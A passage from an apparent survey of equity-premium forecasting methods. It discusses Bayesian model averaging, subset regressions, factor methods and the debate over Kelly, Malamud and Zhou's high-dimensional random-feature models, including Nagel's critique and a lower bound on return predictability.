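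The number of predictors cannot explain the difference between the two countries, since the German study and the best Canadian models both used nine. The Canadian forecasts cover 18 more years, including the oil shock of 1973–75, when many US predictors did unusually well. Canadian and US stocks tend to move together, so the Canadian result is only partly independent confirmation of the US one.

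## Averaging larger models and compressing predictors into factors

The plain mean of one-predictor forecasts ignores every regression that uses several predictors together. With 15 predictors there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible regressions, because each variable can be in or out. Bayesian model averaging uses all of them and weights each forecast by the probability of its model given the data:

$$\hat r = \sum_{i=1}^{2^K} P(M_i \mid D)\,\hat r_i, \qquad P(M_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}$$

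Here $P(M_i)$ is the prior, the probability the forecaster gives model $i$ before seeing the data $D$, and $P(D \mid M_i)$ measures how well the model accounts for those data.

### Why the prior matters so much

The forecaster has to assume in advance how likely each predictor is to belong in the model and how large its slope is likely to be. *Complete Subset Regressions* (Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann, 2012) uses a common version of these assumptions, in which every predictor is equally likely to belong and the slopes of the included predictors come from a normal distribution centred on zero. For uncorrelated predictors with unit variance, that distribution has variance $\sigma^2/(gn)$, so a higher $g$ means that the forecaster expects slopes closer to zero. With this prior, the slope estimates in each regression are the least-squares slopes multiplied by $1/(1+g)$.

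The data then change the odds that a predictor belongs in the model. If the predictors are uncorrelated and the noise variance is known, they multiply the prior odds by

$$\sqrt{\frac{g}{1+g}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{t^2}{2(1+g)}\right)$$

where $t$ is the predictor's t-statistic. With 240 months of data and $g = 1/240$, a t-statistic of 2 multiplies the odds by 0.47. A predictor that most researchers would call significant thus becomes less likely to belong. The reason is that $g = 1/n$, a common default, gives the slopes a variance of $\sigma^2$. A slope one standard deviation from zero would then explain half the variance of monthly returns. Compared with effects of that size, a t-statistic of 2 looks like noise. With $g = 1$, the same slope would explain about 0.4% of the variance, which is a more reasonable expectation, and a t-statistic of 2 multiplies the odds by 1.9.

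For the running example of 15 predictors and 240 months, the table shows the percentage of a predictor's least-squares slope that the averaged forecast keeps.

| Prior chance of belonging | g | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/240 | 10 | 32 | 85 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 24 | 33 | 44 |
| 1/15 | 1/240 | 1 | 3 | 29 |
| 1/15 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

At a t-statistic of 2, the forecaster might keep a third of the slope or almost none of it, depending only on the prior chance that the predictor belongs in the model. That prior chance would hardly matter at a t-statistic of 6, but equity premium predictors do not have t-statistics that high.

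Elliott and colleagues' tests show how large the effect is in practice. They forecast the quarterly US equity premium from 1965 to 2010 with 12 predictors. These are the out-of-sample R² values of Bayesian model averaging, in percent, against the historical average since 1947:

| Expected number of predictors in the model | g = 1/n | g = 1/144 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.48 | −1.42 | 0.58 |
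| 1 | −4.03 | −3.48 | 1.88 |

The averaged forecast beat the benchmark only when the prior implied small slopes. Raising the expected number of predictors improved the forecast in that case and worsened it in the others. As in the comparison of ridge with lasso, small slopes on many predictors did better than nearly full-sized slopes on a few.

Two early studies introduced the method to this literature. Avramov (2002), in *Stock Return Predictability and Model Uncertainty*, found that it forecast better out of sample than choosing a single model by standard selection criteria. This is a weak test, since Goyal and Welch's selected models did so badly. Avramov also found that investors would lose more by ignoring uncertainty about the model than by ignoring estimation error within it.

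Cremers (2002), in *Stock Return Predictability*, states the prior in economic terms and compares a sceptical investor with a confident one. After seeing the data, both are more inclined to believe in predictability. In the working-paper version, the averaged forecasts improved on those from standard model selection, but the out-of-sample evidence of predictability was small. Wachter and Warusawitharana (2009), in *What is the Chance that the Equity Premium Varies over Time?*, go further by stating the prior in terms of the regression's R², which is easier to judge than $g$.

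The method also assumes that one of the models is true. Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo (2014) explain in *Optimal Portfolio Choice under Decision-Based Model Combinations* that the weights converge on a single model as data accumulate. If every model is false, or the relation between predictors and returns keeps changing, the forecaster ends up relying on one regression again.

### Averaging all regressions of one size

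Elliott and colleagues proposed a simpler method, complete subset regression. The forecaster picks a number $k$, runs every regression that contains exactly $k$ of the $K$ predictors, and averages the forecasts with equal weights. With $k = 1$ this is the mean of the one-predictor forecasts, and with $k = K$ it is the kitchen-sink regression.

Each predictor appears in a share $k/K$ of the regressions. If the predictors are uncorrelated, its slope is the same in each of them, so the average keeps exactly $k/K$ of every kitchen-sink slope. Choosing $k$ therefore means choosing the amount of shrinkage. Setting $k/K$ equal to the best common shrinkage factor gives

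$$k^* = K\,\frac{S}{S+V}$$

In the running example, this is about 5 when the total signal is 0.03 and about 2 when it is 0.01. A forecaster who doesn't know how strong the signal is would do reasonably well with $k = 2$. The expected out-of-sample R² against the historical average is then 0.62% with the stronger signal and 0.14% with the weaker one, compared with 0.35% and 0.10% for $k = 1$, and 0.94% and −0.14% for $k = 5$.

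Elliott and colleagues simulated a case with eight uncorrelated predictors, 100 observations and true slopes equal to their standard errors. The best $k$ was 4, as the formula predicts, with an R² of 3.50% against the sample mean. Ridge with its best penalty had the same R², while the best versions of lasso and Bayesian model averaging had 2.16% and 1.32%. When the predictors were correlated, subset regressions beat ridge by at most 0.3 percentage points. But all eight slopes were equal, so the whole signal was in the predictors' common movement, which favours averaging small regressions.

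The results for the US equity premium, from the same quarterly test as above, show how accuracy depends on $k$:

| Predictors in each regression (k) | Number of regressions | Out-of-sample R² against the historical average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 66 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 220 | 3.92 |
| 4 | 495 | 2.99 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 66 | −8.98 |
| 12 | 1 | −16.95 |

Averaging alone does not guarantee accuracy. The forecaster averages the same number of regressions with $k = 2$ and $k = 10$, but the average of the larger regressions forecasts far worse. An equal-weighted average of all 4,096 possible models also does poorly compared with $k = 2$, since about 60% of them contain five, six or seven predictors.

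Much of the difference between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ could come from shrinkage alone. If a forecast departs from the benchmark by the right amount, halving those departures preserves three quarters of the gain. Three quarters of 4.10% is 3.07%, very close to the result for $k = 1$. By the same reasoning, the 1.1-point difference between the two results has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this test cannot show that two predictors are better than one.

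Elliott and colleagues also tried weighting the regressions within each subset by how well they fit the data. For $k = 2$, this raised the R² only from 4.10% to 4.14%. When all the models have the same number of weak predictors, it is hard to tell from their fit which will forecast best.

### Choosing the settings in real time

All the results above use settings that stay fixed for the whole test, and a forecaster could only know afterwards which settings were best. Elliott and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, in which the forecaster uses, at each date, the setting that has worked best so far. This comparison includes bagging, which draws many artificial samples from the data, keeps only the predictors with large t-statistics in each, and averages the resulting forecasts. Both columns give the out-of-sample R² in percent against the historical average.

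| Method | Best setting in hindsight, 1965–2010 | Setting chosen in real time, 1970–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete subset regressions | 4.10 | 1.52 |
| Ridge | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| Bagging | 1.73 | 0.33 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.88 | −1.57 |
| Lasso | 0.07 | −2.14 |
| Elastic net | 0.22 | −4.65 |
| Best single predictor | 2.28 | −9.81 |

Methods that spread small weights over many predictors continued to outperform the benchmark, while those that select only a few fell behind it. Bayesian model averaging went from a gain to a loss because the prior with the best record kept changing.

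For subset regressions, choosing $k$ was not the main difficulty, because the procedure always chose 2 or 3, and both scored about 4% over the longer period. Unless switching between them greatly reduced accuracy, the fall to 1.52% must come from leaving out 1965–1969. Judging by the reported errors, about two thirds of the method's total gain would then have come from the first 20 of 184 quarters, which is a reason not to rely on the 4.10%.

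The ranking at the top is also uncertain. An R² of 1.52% over 164 quarters has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, more than twice the lead over ridge. The best ridge penalty was the heaviest one Elliott and colleagues tried, so a heavier one might have done better still. Bayesian model averaging might also have done better outside the range they tested, since its best result came from the highest $g$ and the highest expected number of predictors.

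### Weighting models by their investment results

Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo object to judging models by statistical fit when an investor wants to make money. They combine 15 one-predictor models with weights that depend on the portfolios each model would have recommended:

1. Each month, every model produces a full probability distribution for next month's premium.
2. From each distribution, work out how an investor with a relative risk aversion of five would divide money between stocks and Treasury bills.
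3. When the return is known, calculate what each portfolio earned.
4. Raise the weights of the models whose portfolios have done well, counting recent months more heavily.

They call the score in step 3 a certainty-equivalent return, the safe return that the investor would value as highly as the portfolio. For a single month with a known outcome, their formula reduces to the portfolio's actual return.

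This score favors forecasts with the right sign, as the Clark–West test does, but has no separate penalty for forecasts that are too large. Suppose that a model forecasts a premium of $f$ and the actual premium is $r$. Compared with a forecast of zero, the model reduces the squared error by $2fr - f^2$. The portfolio's profit over Treasury bills is roughly proportional to $fr$, with no $f^2$ subtracted, because the investor holds more stocks when the forecast is higher. Other parts of the method limit the size of the forecasts. The prior on the slopes is equivalent to $g = 1$, which halves every estimate, and the weights must be positive and add up to one.

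In monthly forecasts for 1947–2010, the method had an out-of-sample R² of 2.32% against the historical average, compared with 0.39% for Bayesian model averaging. Its utility gain over that benchmark was 0.94% a year, while Bayesian model averaging had a small loss. Most of the improvement disappeared when Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo let the weights change over time without depending on past investment results, so the improvement came mainly from learning from those results.

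A monthly R² of 2.32% is more than four times what usually counts as good, yet 13 of the 15 models predicted less accurately than the historical average on their own. The gain must therefore come from shifting weight between models at the right times. Estimated weights have performed poorly elsewhere, so the result needs support from other samples before an investor should expect similar performance.

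### Principal components

Instead of averaging forecasts, a forecaster can compress the predictors into principal components and regress the premium on the first few. The first component is the weighted sum of the predictors with the highest variance, holding the sum of squared weights fixed. Each later component has the highest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

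Compressing predictors into factors is also a form of shrinkage, because it keeps the full estimated effect of the main directions in which the predictors move and drops the rest. Averaging and ridge also shrink the main directions less than the others, but without a sharp cutoff. The table uses the running example with 15 predictors, 240 months, a total signal of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of predictors. As before, the signal is either in the movement that all predictors share or in the differences between them.

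| Method | Common movement kept (%) | Each difference kept (%) | R², signal in common movement (%) | R², signal in differences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset regressions, k = 1 | 53 | 3 | 2.16 | 0.07 |
| Subset regressions, k = 2 | 71 | 9 | 2.42 | 0.26 |
| Ridge, penalty of 500 | 79 | 19 | 2.32 | 0.55 |
| One principal component | 100 | 0 | 2.51 | −0.40 |

A principal component does best when returns respond to what the predictors have in common, but even then its advantage is small. If returns respond to the differences between predictors, it misses the signal completely, and estimating its slope still adds error to the forecast. The method chooses components without using returns, so the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones that help predict returns.

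Neely, Rapach and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting the Equity Risk Premium*, applied the method to 28 predictors. Half were standard variables like those of Goyal and Welch, and half were technical indicators, which are buy or sell signals based on past prices and trading volume. One indicator signals "buy" when the average price over the last two months is above the average over the last twelve. A statistical rule usually selected three components. Neely and colleagues replaced negative forecasts with zero.

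For the 516 months from 1966 to 2008, the out-of-sample R² against the historical average was 1.66%. Over the same months, the mean of the 14 one-predictor forecasts from the standard variables had an R² of 0.63%. Another method adds the dividend-price ratio to a twenty-year average of earnings growth and subtracts the bill rate, and its R² was 1.18%. It estimates no slopes, much like Campbell and Thompson's forecasts with fixed coefficients.

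The comparison with the mean forecast somewhat favors the components, because they also use the technical indicators. A single component from the 14 standard variables alone scored 0.96%. Compressing those variables instead of averaging their forecasts therefore added about 0.3 points, and using the indicators and more components added another 0.7. Neely and colleagues argue that the two groups of predictors complement each other. The indicators tend to pick up falls in the premium when a recession starts, and the standard variables pick up its rise near the end.

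They also checked whether the best of their 29 forecasts could have done so well by luck. The test gave a p-value of 4.7%. It accounts for the forecasts they tried, but not for all the predictors that earlier researchers had discarded.

Buncic and Tischhauser (2015), in *Macroeconomic Factors and Equity Premium Predictability*, re-examined the version of the forecast that Neely and colleagues published in 2014. They improved it by adding a large set of macroeconomic series, but all their forecasts, including the original, became considerably weaker relative to the historical average from 1992 onwards.

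### Partial least squares

Partial least squares builds its factors with the target in view, so a predictor counts for more if it has moved with later returns. Kelly and Pruitt (2013), in *Market Expectations in the Cross-Section of Present Values*, used it to extract a single factor from the book-to-market ratios of many groups of stocks. Souza (2021), in *Dissecting Market Expectations in the Cross-Section of Book-to-Market Ratios*, sets out the three steps:

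1. For each group of stocks, regress its book-to-market ratio on the market return over the following month or year. The slope measures how closely that ratio has been related to later returns.
2. At each date, regress the ratios of all the groups on those slopes. The result is one number per date, the factor.
3. Regress the market return on the earlier value of the factor, and use the latest value to make the forecast.

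Ordinary partial least squares with one factor has a close connection to averaging. If the predictors all have the same variance, the factor is

$$F_t = \sum_j \hat b_j\,(x_{j,t} - \bar x_j)$$

where $\hat b_j$ is the slope from a regression on predictor $j$ alone. This is $K$ times the distance between the mean one-predictor forecast and the historical average. Partial least squares thus leans in the same direction as the mean forecast, but it re-estimates how far to lean. That removes much of the shrinkage. With uncorrelated predictors it removes all of it, and the forecast is identical to the kitchen-sink regression's. The method needs strongly correlated predictors to do well, and book-to-market ratios of different groups of stocks certainly are.

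Kelly and Pruitt reported an out-of-sample R² of 13% for annual market returns and 0.9% for monthly ones. Souza replicated their main results with data for 1930–2010, then repeated the tests with data for 1926–2019. The forecasts in this table use 100 groups of stocks and start in 1980. The benchmark is the historical average of the return being forecast, and the figures are in percent.

| Forecast target | Annual, data to 2010 | Annual, data to 2019 | Monthly, data to 2010 | Monthly, data to 2019 |
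|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market return | 14.07 | 8.21 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Equity premium | 9.26 | 2.76 | −0.19 | −0.35 |

Kelly and Pruitt's main results are for the market return, which includes the Treasury bill rate. The method was always less successful with the equity premium, and most of its success there disappeared in the longer sample. With 6 or 25 groups instead of 100, the annual R² for the premium was negative by 2019. Even with data to 2010, the result for 100 groups depended on details of how the ratios were transformed. Using the ratios instead of their logarithms lowered the R² from 9.26% to −7.25%, and not dividing each ratio by its standard deviation lowered it to −7.60%.

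Timing explains much of the change. The forecasts correctly predicted poor returns in 2002 and during the financial crisis, shortly before the original sample ended. Afterward, they kept predicting low returns that did not occur.

Kelly and Pruitt replied that Souza's results came mainly from "ill-advised implementation choices". They defended their own choices as the natural ones and said their findings had held up well since publication. Some of Souza's variations are debatable, but a longer sample is a reasonable test of any forecast. Welch and colleagues also found that the factor predicted the monthly premium less accurately than the historical average did.

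The annual data cannot settle the dispute. By the rough formula used earlier, an R² of 9.26% over 31 years has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and an R² of 2.76% over 40 years has a standard error of about 5. The original annual gain was poorly supported, so its decline is weak evidence of a real change.

In *Does the kitchen-sink model work forecasting the equity premium?*, Yin (2022) instead applied partial least squares to the standard market-wide predictors and used cross-validation to choose the number of factors at each date. Yin reports that the forecasts beat the historical average and beat many shrinkage and combination methods by a statistically and economically significant margin. The number of factors is critical because each additional factor brings the forecast closer to the kitchen-sink regression, and cross-validation is less reliable with such slow-moving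 predictors.

Contrary to Yin, Baetje (2018), in *Does a lot help a lot?*, found that averaged forecasts predicted the equity premium consistently better than factor methods did. The study used 124 economic and financial series, with forecasts starting in February 1975. Principal components and Kelly and Pruitt's method both fitted past returns very well, but their out-of-sample errors were highly volatile. The much larger number of series may explain part of the disagreement with Yin, since a method that weights predictors by their past relation with returns has more chances to fit noise when there are more predictors. Baetje's test is also demanding because its starting date excludes most of the oil-shock period.

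## Models with more parameters than observations

The kitchen-sink regression fails because it estimates too many coefficients from too little data, but Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* for estimating far more. They turn 15 standard predictors into as many as 12,000, fit these to as little as 12 months of returns, and report that trading results improve as the number of predictors grows. Kelly works at the investment firm AQR Capital Management as well as at Yale, and Malamud is a consultant to AQR. AQR may or may not use similar methods, according to the paper's disclaimer.

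### Turning 15 predictors into 12,000

Nobody knows the form of the relation between predictors and returns. The bill rate might matter only when share prices are high, for example. A weighted sum of enough nonlinear transformations can approximate any smooth relation, so Kelly and colleagues generate the transformations at random. Their 15 predictors are 14 monthly variables from Goyal and Welch and the previous month's market return. If $G_t$ is the list of their values in month $t$, each pair of random features is

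$$\sin(\gamma\,\omega_i'G_t), \qquad \cos(\gamma\,\omega_i'G_t)$$

where $\omega_i$ is a set of 15 random weights from a normal distribution, and $\gamma$ controls how nonlinear the features are. Drawing 6,000 sets of weights gives 12,000 features, although no new data have entered the model. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's 2022 working paper describes the test:

1. Take the latest 12, 60 or 120 months of US market returns, each divided by the standard deviation of returns over the previous year.
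2. Run a ridge regression of these returns on the features, without an intercept.
3. Put the latest features into the equation to forecast next month's return.
4. Take a position in the market equal to the forecast, selling short if it is negative.
5. Move the window forward a month and repeat until the end of 2020.

They do all this 1,000 times with new random weights and average the results.

With 12 months and 12,000 features, a regression has 1,000 coefficients per observation. As the ridge penalty approaches zero, the regression approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm or "ridgeless" solution. More features allow a perfect fit with smaller coefficients, so adding them is itself a form of shrinkage. This shrinkage may not be enough, since Shen and Xiu proved that such a fit forecasts less accurately than always predicting zero when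 signals are weak.

### What the theorem says

Suppose that returns depend on a very large number of features and that the forecaster's model includes a share $q$ of them. Kelly and colleagues prove that, with the best ridge penalty, the expected out-of-sample R² (measured against a forecast of zero) and the expected Sharpe ratio both rise with $q$. Under these assumptions, the forecaster should use the largest model available.

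The proof assumes that the true coefficients are random draws with a mean of zero and equal variance, so predictive power is spread evenly over the features. It also assumes that the included features have the same statistical structure as the omitted ones and are not too strongly correlated with them. The result holds only in the limit as the numbers of features and observations grow in proportion.

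Shen and Xiu's approximation for ridge shows that the most important condition is that new features add signal. Doubling the number of features halves the out-of-sample R² if the new ones carry no signal, but doubles it if they also double the true R². The theorem covers the second case because it assumes that every new feature adds its own signal. That assumption is strong when all the features come from the same 15 predictors, since later features increasingly repeat earlier ones. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which reruns the 12-month test, stops at 600 features on the grounds that the gains disappear beyond 50 features per observation.

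### The reported gains

The table compares a model using the 12,000 features with a ridge regression on the original 15 predictors, both with a heavy penalty. The information ratio is the Sharpe ratio of the part of a strategy's return that a constant holding of the market cannot explain. Both ratios are annual.

| Window | Model | Out-of-sample R² against zero (%) | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio (t-statistic) |
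|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 predictors | −3.8 | 0.46 | 0.33 (3.1) |
| 12 months | 12,000 features | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.31 (2.9) |
| 60 months | 15 predictors | −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.10 (0.9) |
| 60 months | 12,000 features | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.25 (2.3) |
| 120 months | 15 predictors | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.13 (1.2) |
| 120 months | 12,000 features | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.24 (2.2) |

The R² figures measure the forecasts against a forecast of zero, so they do not show that the forecasts beat the historical average. By the calculation in the first section, a forecast equal to the true average premium would have an R² of about 1.4% on this measure. Dividing returns by their past volatility also raises the R² slightly, because even a constant premium is larger relative to volatility in calm times and therefore looks predictable. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, estimates that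 this effect alone creates a monthly R² of 0.43%.

Kelly and colleagues put more weight on the trading results. Most of their models have a negative R² against a forecast of zero, but many of them make money. This can happen because the Sharpe ratio, like the Clark–West test, does not depend on the scale of the forecasts.

In the 12-month window, where the number of features per observation is highest, the strategy with 12,000 features had no higher an information ratio than the one with 15 predictors. The two strategies were not the same, however, as the larger one had an information ratio of 0.26 relative to the smaller (t = 2.5). Its advantage is clearer in the longer windows.

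### Why the forecast becomes an average of recent returns

Kelly and colleagues thank Nagel as the editor of their paper, and they credit the editor with pointing out that a short window might produce something like momentum, the strategy of buying after prices have risen. Nagel later worked out the algebra for the minimum-norm regression. Let $Z$ be the table of features in the window, with one row per month, let $r$ be the list of returns that followed, and let $z_t$ be today's features. The forecast is

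$$\hat r_{t+1} = z_t'\,Z'(ZZ')^{-1}\,r = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

so it is a weighted sum of the returns in the window. The term $z_t'Z'$ measures how similar today's features are to those of each past month. The inverse adjusts for the similarity of the past months to one another, so that near-duplicates do not count twice.

With thousands of random features, the similarity between today and month $s$ is close to

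$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\lVert x_t - x_s\rVert^2\right)$$

where $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the original predictors in those months. It equals one when the predictors have the same values and falls towards zero as they move apart. A forecaster could therefore skip the 12,000 features and compute almost the same forecast directly from the 15 predictors.

A three-month window is enough to show what the weights look like. In the calm case below, adjacent months have a similarity of 0.40, and months two apart have a similarity of 0.30. In the volatile case, the predictors vary more and all squared distances double, which squares every similarity.

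| Months before today | Similarity, calm | Weight on return, calm | Similarity, volatile | Weight on return, volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | 0.54 | | 0.24 |

The latest return gets the most weight, so the forecast is high after good months and low after bad ones. All the weights fall by more than half when the predictors are volatile. The forecast therefore works like a momentum strategy that takes smaller positions in volatile periods, although the weights would be the same whether or not returns had any momentum.

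The weights in ordinary least squares also depend only on the predictors, so this is not a flaw in itself. With ninety years of data, the months most similar to today would be scattered over several decades, and the returns that followed them would contain information about the current values of the predictors. With 12 months of data and slow-moving predictors, the most similar month is nearly always the most recent one.

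Kelly and colleagues also divide each feature by its standard deviation within the window, so the exact formula no longer applies. Nagel found that a slightly adjusted version still matches their results closely, with correlations of 0.99 for the weights on the latest return and 0.93 for the forecasts.

### Nagel's tests

Nagel built a simple strategy to imitate this pattern without estimating any coefficients. It gives the last 12 returns linearly declining weights and divides the weighted sum by the average variance of the 15 predictors over the window. Its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the minimum-norm regression on 12,000 features. After controlling for the market and the simple strategy, the regression's abnormal return fell by about two thirds and was no longer significant (t = 0.9).

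Kelly and colleagues had made a similar comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. Their strategy's returns had a correlation of only 42% with those of a momentum strategy, and it earned 5.8% a year beyond what momentum explained (t = 3.0). But their momentum strategy weighted the 12 returns equally and adjusted for the volatility of returns, not of the predictors. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. Predictor volatility also offers a simpler explanation for why their strategy cut its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions. Nagel's strategy also tends to reduce its positions ahead of recessions, because predictor volatility rises.

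Nagel added noise to the market's returns so that good months tended to precede bad ones. If the regression could detect patterns in the window, its forecasts should have stopped following momentum. They still followed it, and the resulting strategy had an information ratio of −0.19.

No method could have found these reversals in 12 months. Under Nagel's parameters, the correlation between one month's return and the next is only about −0.12, while its standard error in a 12-month sample is about 0.29. But a regression that failed to learn them would have earned zero on average, so the loss is more informative than the failure to profit. The algebra predicts this loss, although its t-statistic of −1.8 is not strong evidence on its own.

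Nagel also kept the original returns and replaced each predictor with a scrambled version. He split every monthly change in the predictor into an expected part and a surprise, then randomly chose whether to reverse the sign of each surprise. This removes most of the information about whether the predictor was high or low, but preserves how slowly it moves and when it was volatile. The information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. A strategy that relied on the predictors' values should have done much worse.

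*Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly and Malamud, 2025) reports an earlier placebo test with a different outcome. The strategy stopped working when it used artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones. Nagel points out that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the test also removed the signal for when to take smaller positions.

Nagel's explanation fits both tests, but neither it nor the tests rule out that predictor volatility contains real information about future returns. Even if it does, the regression would be using that information because of how it measures similarity, not because it had learned it from the 12 returns in the window.

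### How much can 12 months teach?

Nagel also calculated the Sharpe ratio that a minimum-norm regression should achieve if the theory is right and the forecaster has all the relevant features. The main case assumes that the features truly explain a sixth of the variance in monthly returns, far more than most researchers would consider plausible.

| Features | Noise in returns | Expected annual Sharpe ratio, 12-month window |
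|---|---|---|
| 120 | Five sixths of variance | 0.17 |
| 1,200 | Five sixths of variance | 0.06 |
| 12,000 | Five sixths of variance | 0.02 |
| 12,000 | None | 0.10 |

Twelve observations can provide information about at most 12 combinations of the coefficients. If the signal is spread over 12,000 features, nearly all of it lies outside those combinations. Even if returns had no noise, the expected Sharpe ratio would be only about a third of the information ratio that Kelly and colleagues report. Their theory therefore cannot explain their results at this sample size.

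Kelly and Malamud's best answer to Nagel's calculation is to distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity. The calculation assumes uncorrelated features, but 12,000 features made from 15 predictors are highly correlated, so the data contain far fewer distinct directions. That would raise the attainable Sharpe ratio. But even 120 uncorrelated features with an implausibly strong signal give a Sharpe ratio of only 0.17. And if the effective number is that small, the results provide little evidence about the value of having 12,000 features.

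The limit becomes less severe with longer windows, although Nagel found that the forecasts still behaved like volatility-scaled momentum with windows of 60 and 120 months. Nagel does not reject large models in general. With suitable shrinkage, they may well beat small models that leave out useful predictors.

### Other objections and the reply

In a 2023 comment that Nagel summarises, Jonathan Berk objected that nobody could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 sets of random features. The objection is correct but matters little with 12,000 features, because every set then gives nearly the same forecasts.

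Sets with few features differ a great deal from one another. Daniel Buncic (2025) therefore averaged the forecasts across sets before measuring their performance, and results no longer improved with the number of features. Averaging cancels much of the randomness that had made the small models look worse than necessary. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is in effect one large model, since 1,000 models with two features each use 2,000 features in total. They are right, but this means an investor can get the benefit by averaging small regressions, as forecasters had done since Rapach and colleagues' work in 2010.

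Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi (2025) showed that errors in measuring the predictors can limit the gains from complexity. This matters for variables such as inflation and book values, which imperfectly measure what investors know. Hasan Fallahgoul (2025) used information theory to argue that no method can learn a complex relation from samples as small as these. That argument is broader than Nagel's, which concerns one kind of regression, but it does not explain why the strategy made money.

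Elmore and Strauss (2025) studied regressions with a heavy penalty, while Nagel focused on those with almost none. Forecasts from a 12-month window had a 97.5% correlation with the average return over the past 12 months. Elmore and Strauss found no increase in Sharpe ratios or utility gains from adding features.

The absence of an intercept may contribute to this. A feature that hardly moves within the window acts much like a constant, so its coefficient picks up the average return. Dividing the feature by its very small standard deviation makes it large, so the penalty shrinks its coefficient very little. *Virtue or Mirage?* suggests that omitting the intercept can also matter when predicting exchange rates. It found only modest gains from random features, mostly in very small samples, and the best trading results collapsed once the regressions included an intercept.

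Kelly and Malamud maintain that these challenges barely affect their theory or their findings. They are largely right about the theorem, because none of the critics found an error in the proof. Their claim is less convincing for the 12-month trading results, which Nagel can explain without any learning from the training window. His explanation also correctly predicts what happens when the returns or the predictors change.

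### A lower bound on true predictability

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a lower bound on the true predictability of returns. A method's out-of-sample R² understates this predictability if the method forecasts badly because it has too little data.

Write each return as a predictable part plus a shock with variance $\sigma^2$. Ridge forecasts are weighted sums of past returns, so they also contain a weighted sum of past shocks. If the shocks are independent of the weights, this adds $\sigma^2$ times the sum of squared weights to the forecast's squared error. Let $L$ be the average of that sum over the test period. Chen and colleagues call it the limits-to-learning gap. Ignoring any further error from signal that the method misses,

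$$\text{mean squared error} \;\ge\; \sigma^2(1+L)$$

and rearranging gives

$$R^2_{true} \;\ge\; \frac{R^2_{OOS} + L}{1+L}$$

where both R² values use a forecast of zero as the benchmark. The forecaster can calculate $L$ from the predictors alone.

In the running example, least squares with 15 predictors and 240 months has $L = 15/240 = 0.0625$ and an out-of-sample R² of −3.16%. The formula gives

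$$\frac{-0.0316 + 0.0625}{1.0625} = 2.9\%$$

which is exactly the share of variance that the predictors truly explain. A useless set of predictors would have scored about −6.25%, so a loss of only 3.16% is evidence of a signal. For ridge, the formula gives a minimum and not the exact value, because shrinkage also removes some of the signal.

Chen and colleagues applied the bound to market returns and 13 of the Goyal–Welch variables. They first standardized each series using its mean and standard deviation over the previous 36 months, limited extreme values, and removed the part that its own previous value predicts. They then estimated ridge regressions with up to 20,000 random features on data for 1933–1989 and tested them on 1990–2024.

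For market returns, the out-of-sample R² was negative, but the lower bound on the true monthly R² was about 20%. With an allowance for sampling error, the bound was 19% with one type of random feature and 9% with another. These are the highest values across many model sizes, so they are less certain than the stated 95% confidence level implies.

A true R² of 20% would be extraordinary. Chen and colleagues show that the average squared Sharpe ratio available to someone who knew the true relation is $R^2/(1-R^2)$. The monthly Sharpe ratio would then be

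$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{0.80}} = 0.5$$

or about 1.7 a year. By Nagel's formula, a strategy with positions proportional to the true expected return would have an overall Sharpe ratio of about 1.4, because its positions vary in size. Simply holding the market from 1927 to 2005 gave about 0.3. Even the lower figure of 9% implies a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 by the first calculation.

### Return shocks that enter the predictors

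Chen and colleagues write that they make no assumptions about how the predictors and the predictable part of returns behave over time, but they assume that return shocks are independent of the predictors at all dates, including later ones. This cannot be true of the dividend-price ratio. If an unexpected rally lifts share prices by 10%, the ratio falls by about 10% in the same month, because dividends have hardly changed. The same is true of the earnings-price and book-to-market ratios. The assumption also fails for the market return, which is one of the predictors.

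Removing persistence from the data makes the overlap more direct, because most of the dividend-price ratio's movement is persistent and what remains is mainly the latest change in prices.

The bound can fail without independence. Suppose that returns are pure noise and that past returns are among the predictors. A forecaster gives the January return a weight equal to the February return, and the February return a weight equal to minus the January return. The two terms cancel, so the forecast is always zero and its out-of-sample R² against zero is zero. But the squared weights are positive, so $L$ is positive, and the formula gives a positive minimum for predictability even though returns are unpredictable. Multiplying both weights by a large enough number brings that minimum arbitrarily close to 100%.

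No one would use that forecast, and ridge regression does not choose its weights this way. The example shows only that the assumption is essential, not that the estimate of 20% is wrong.

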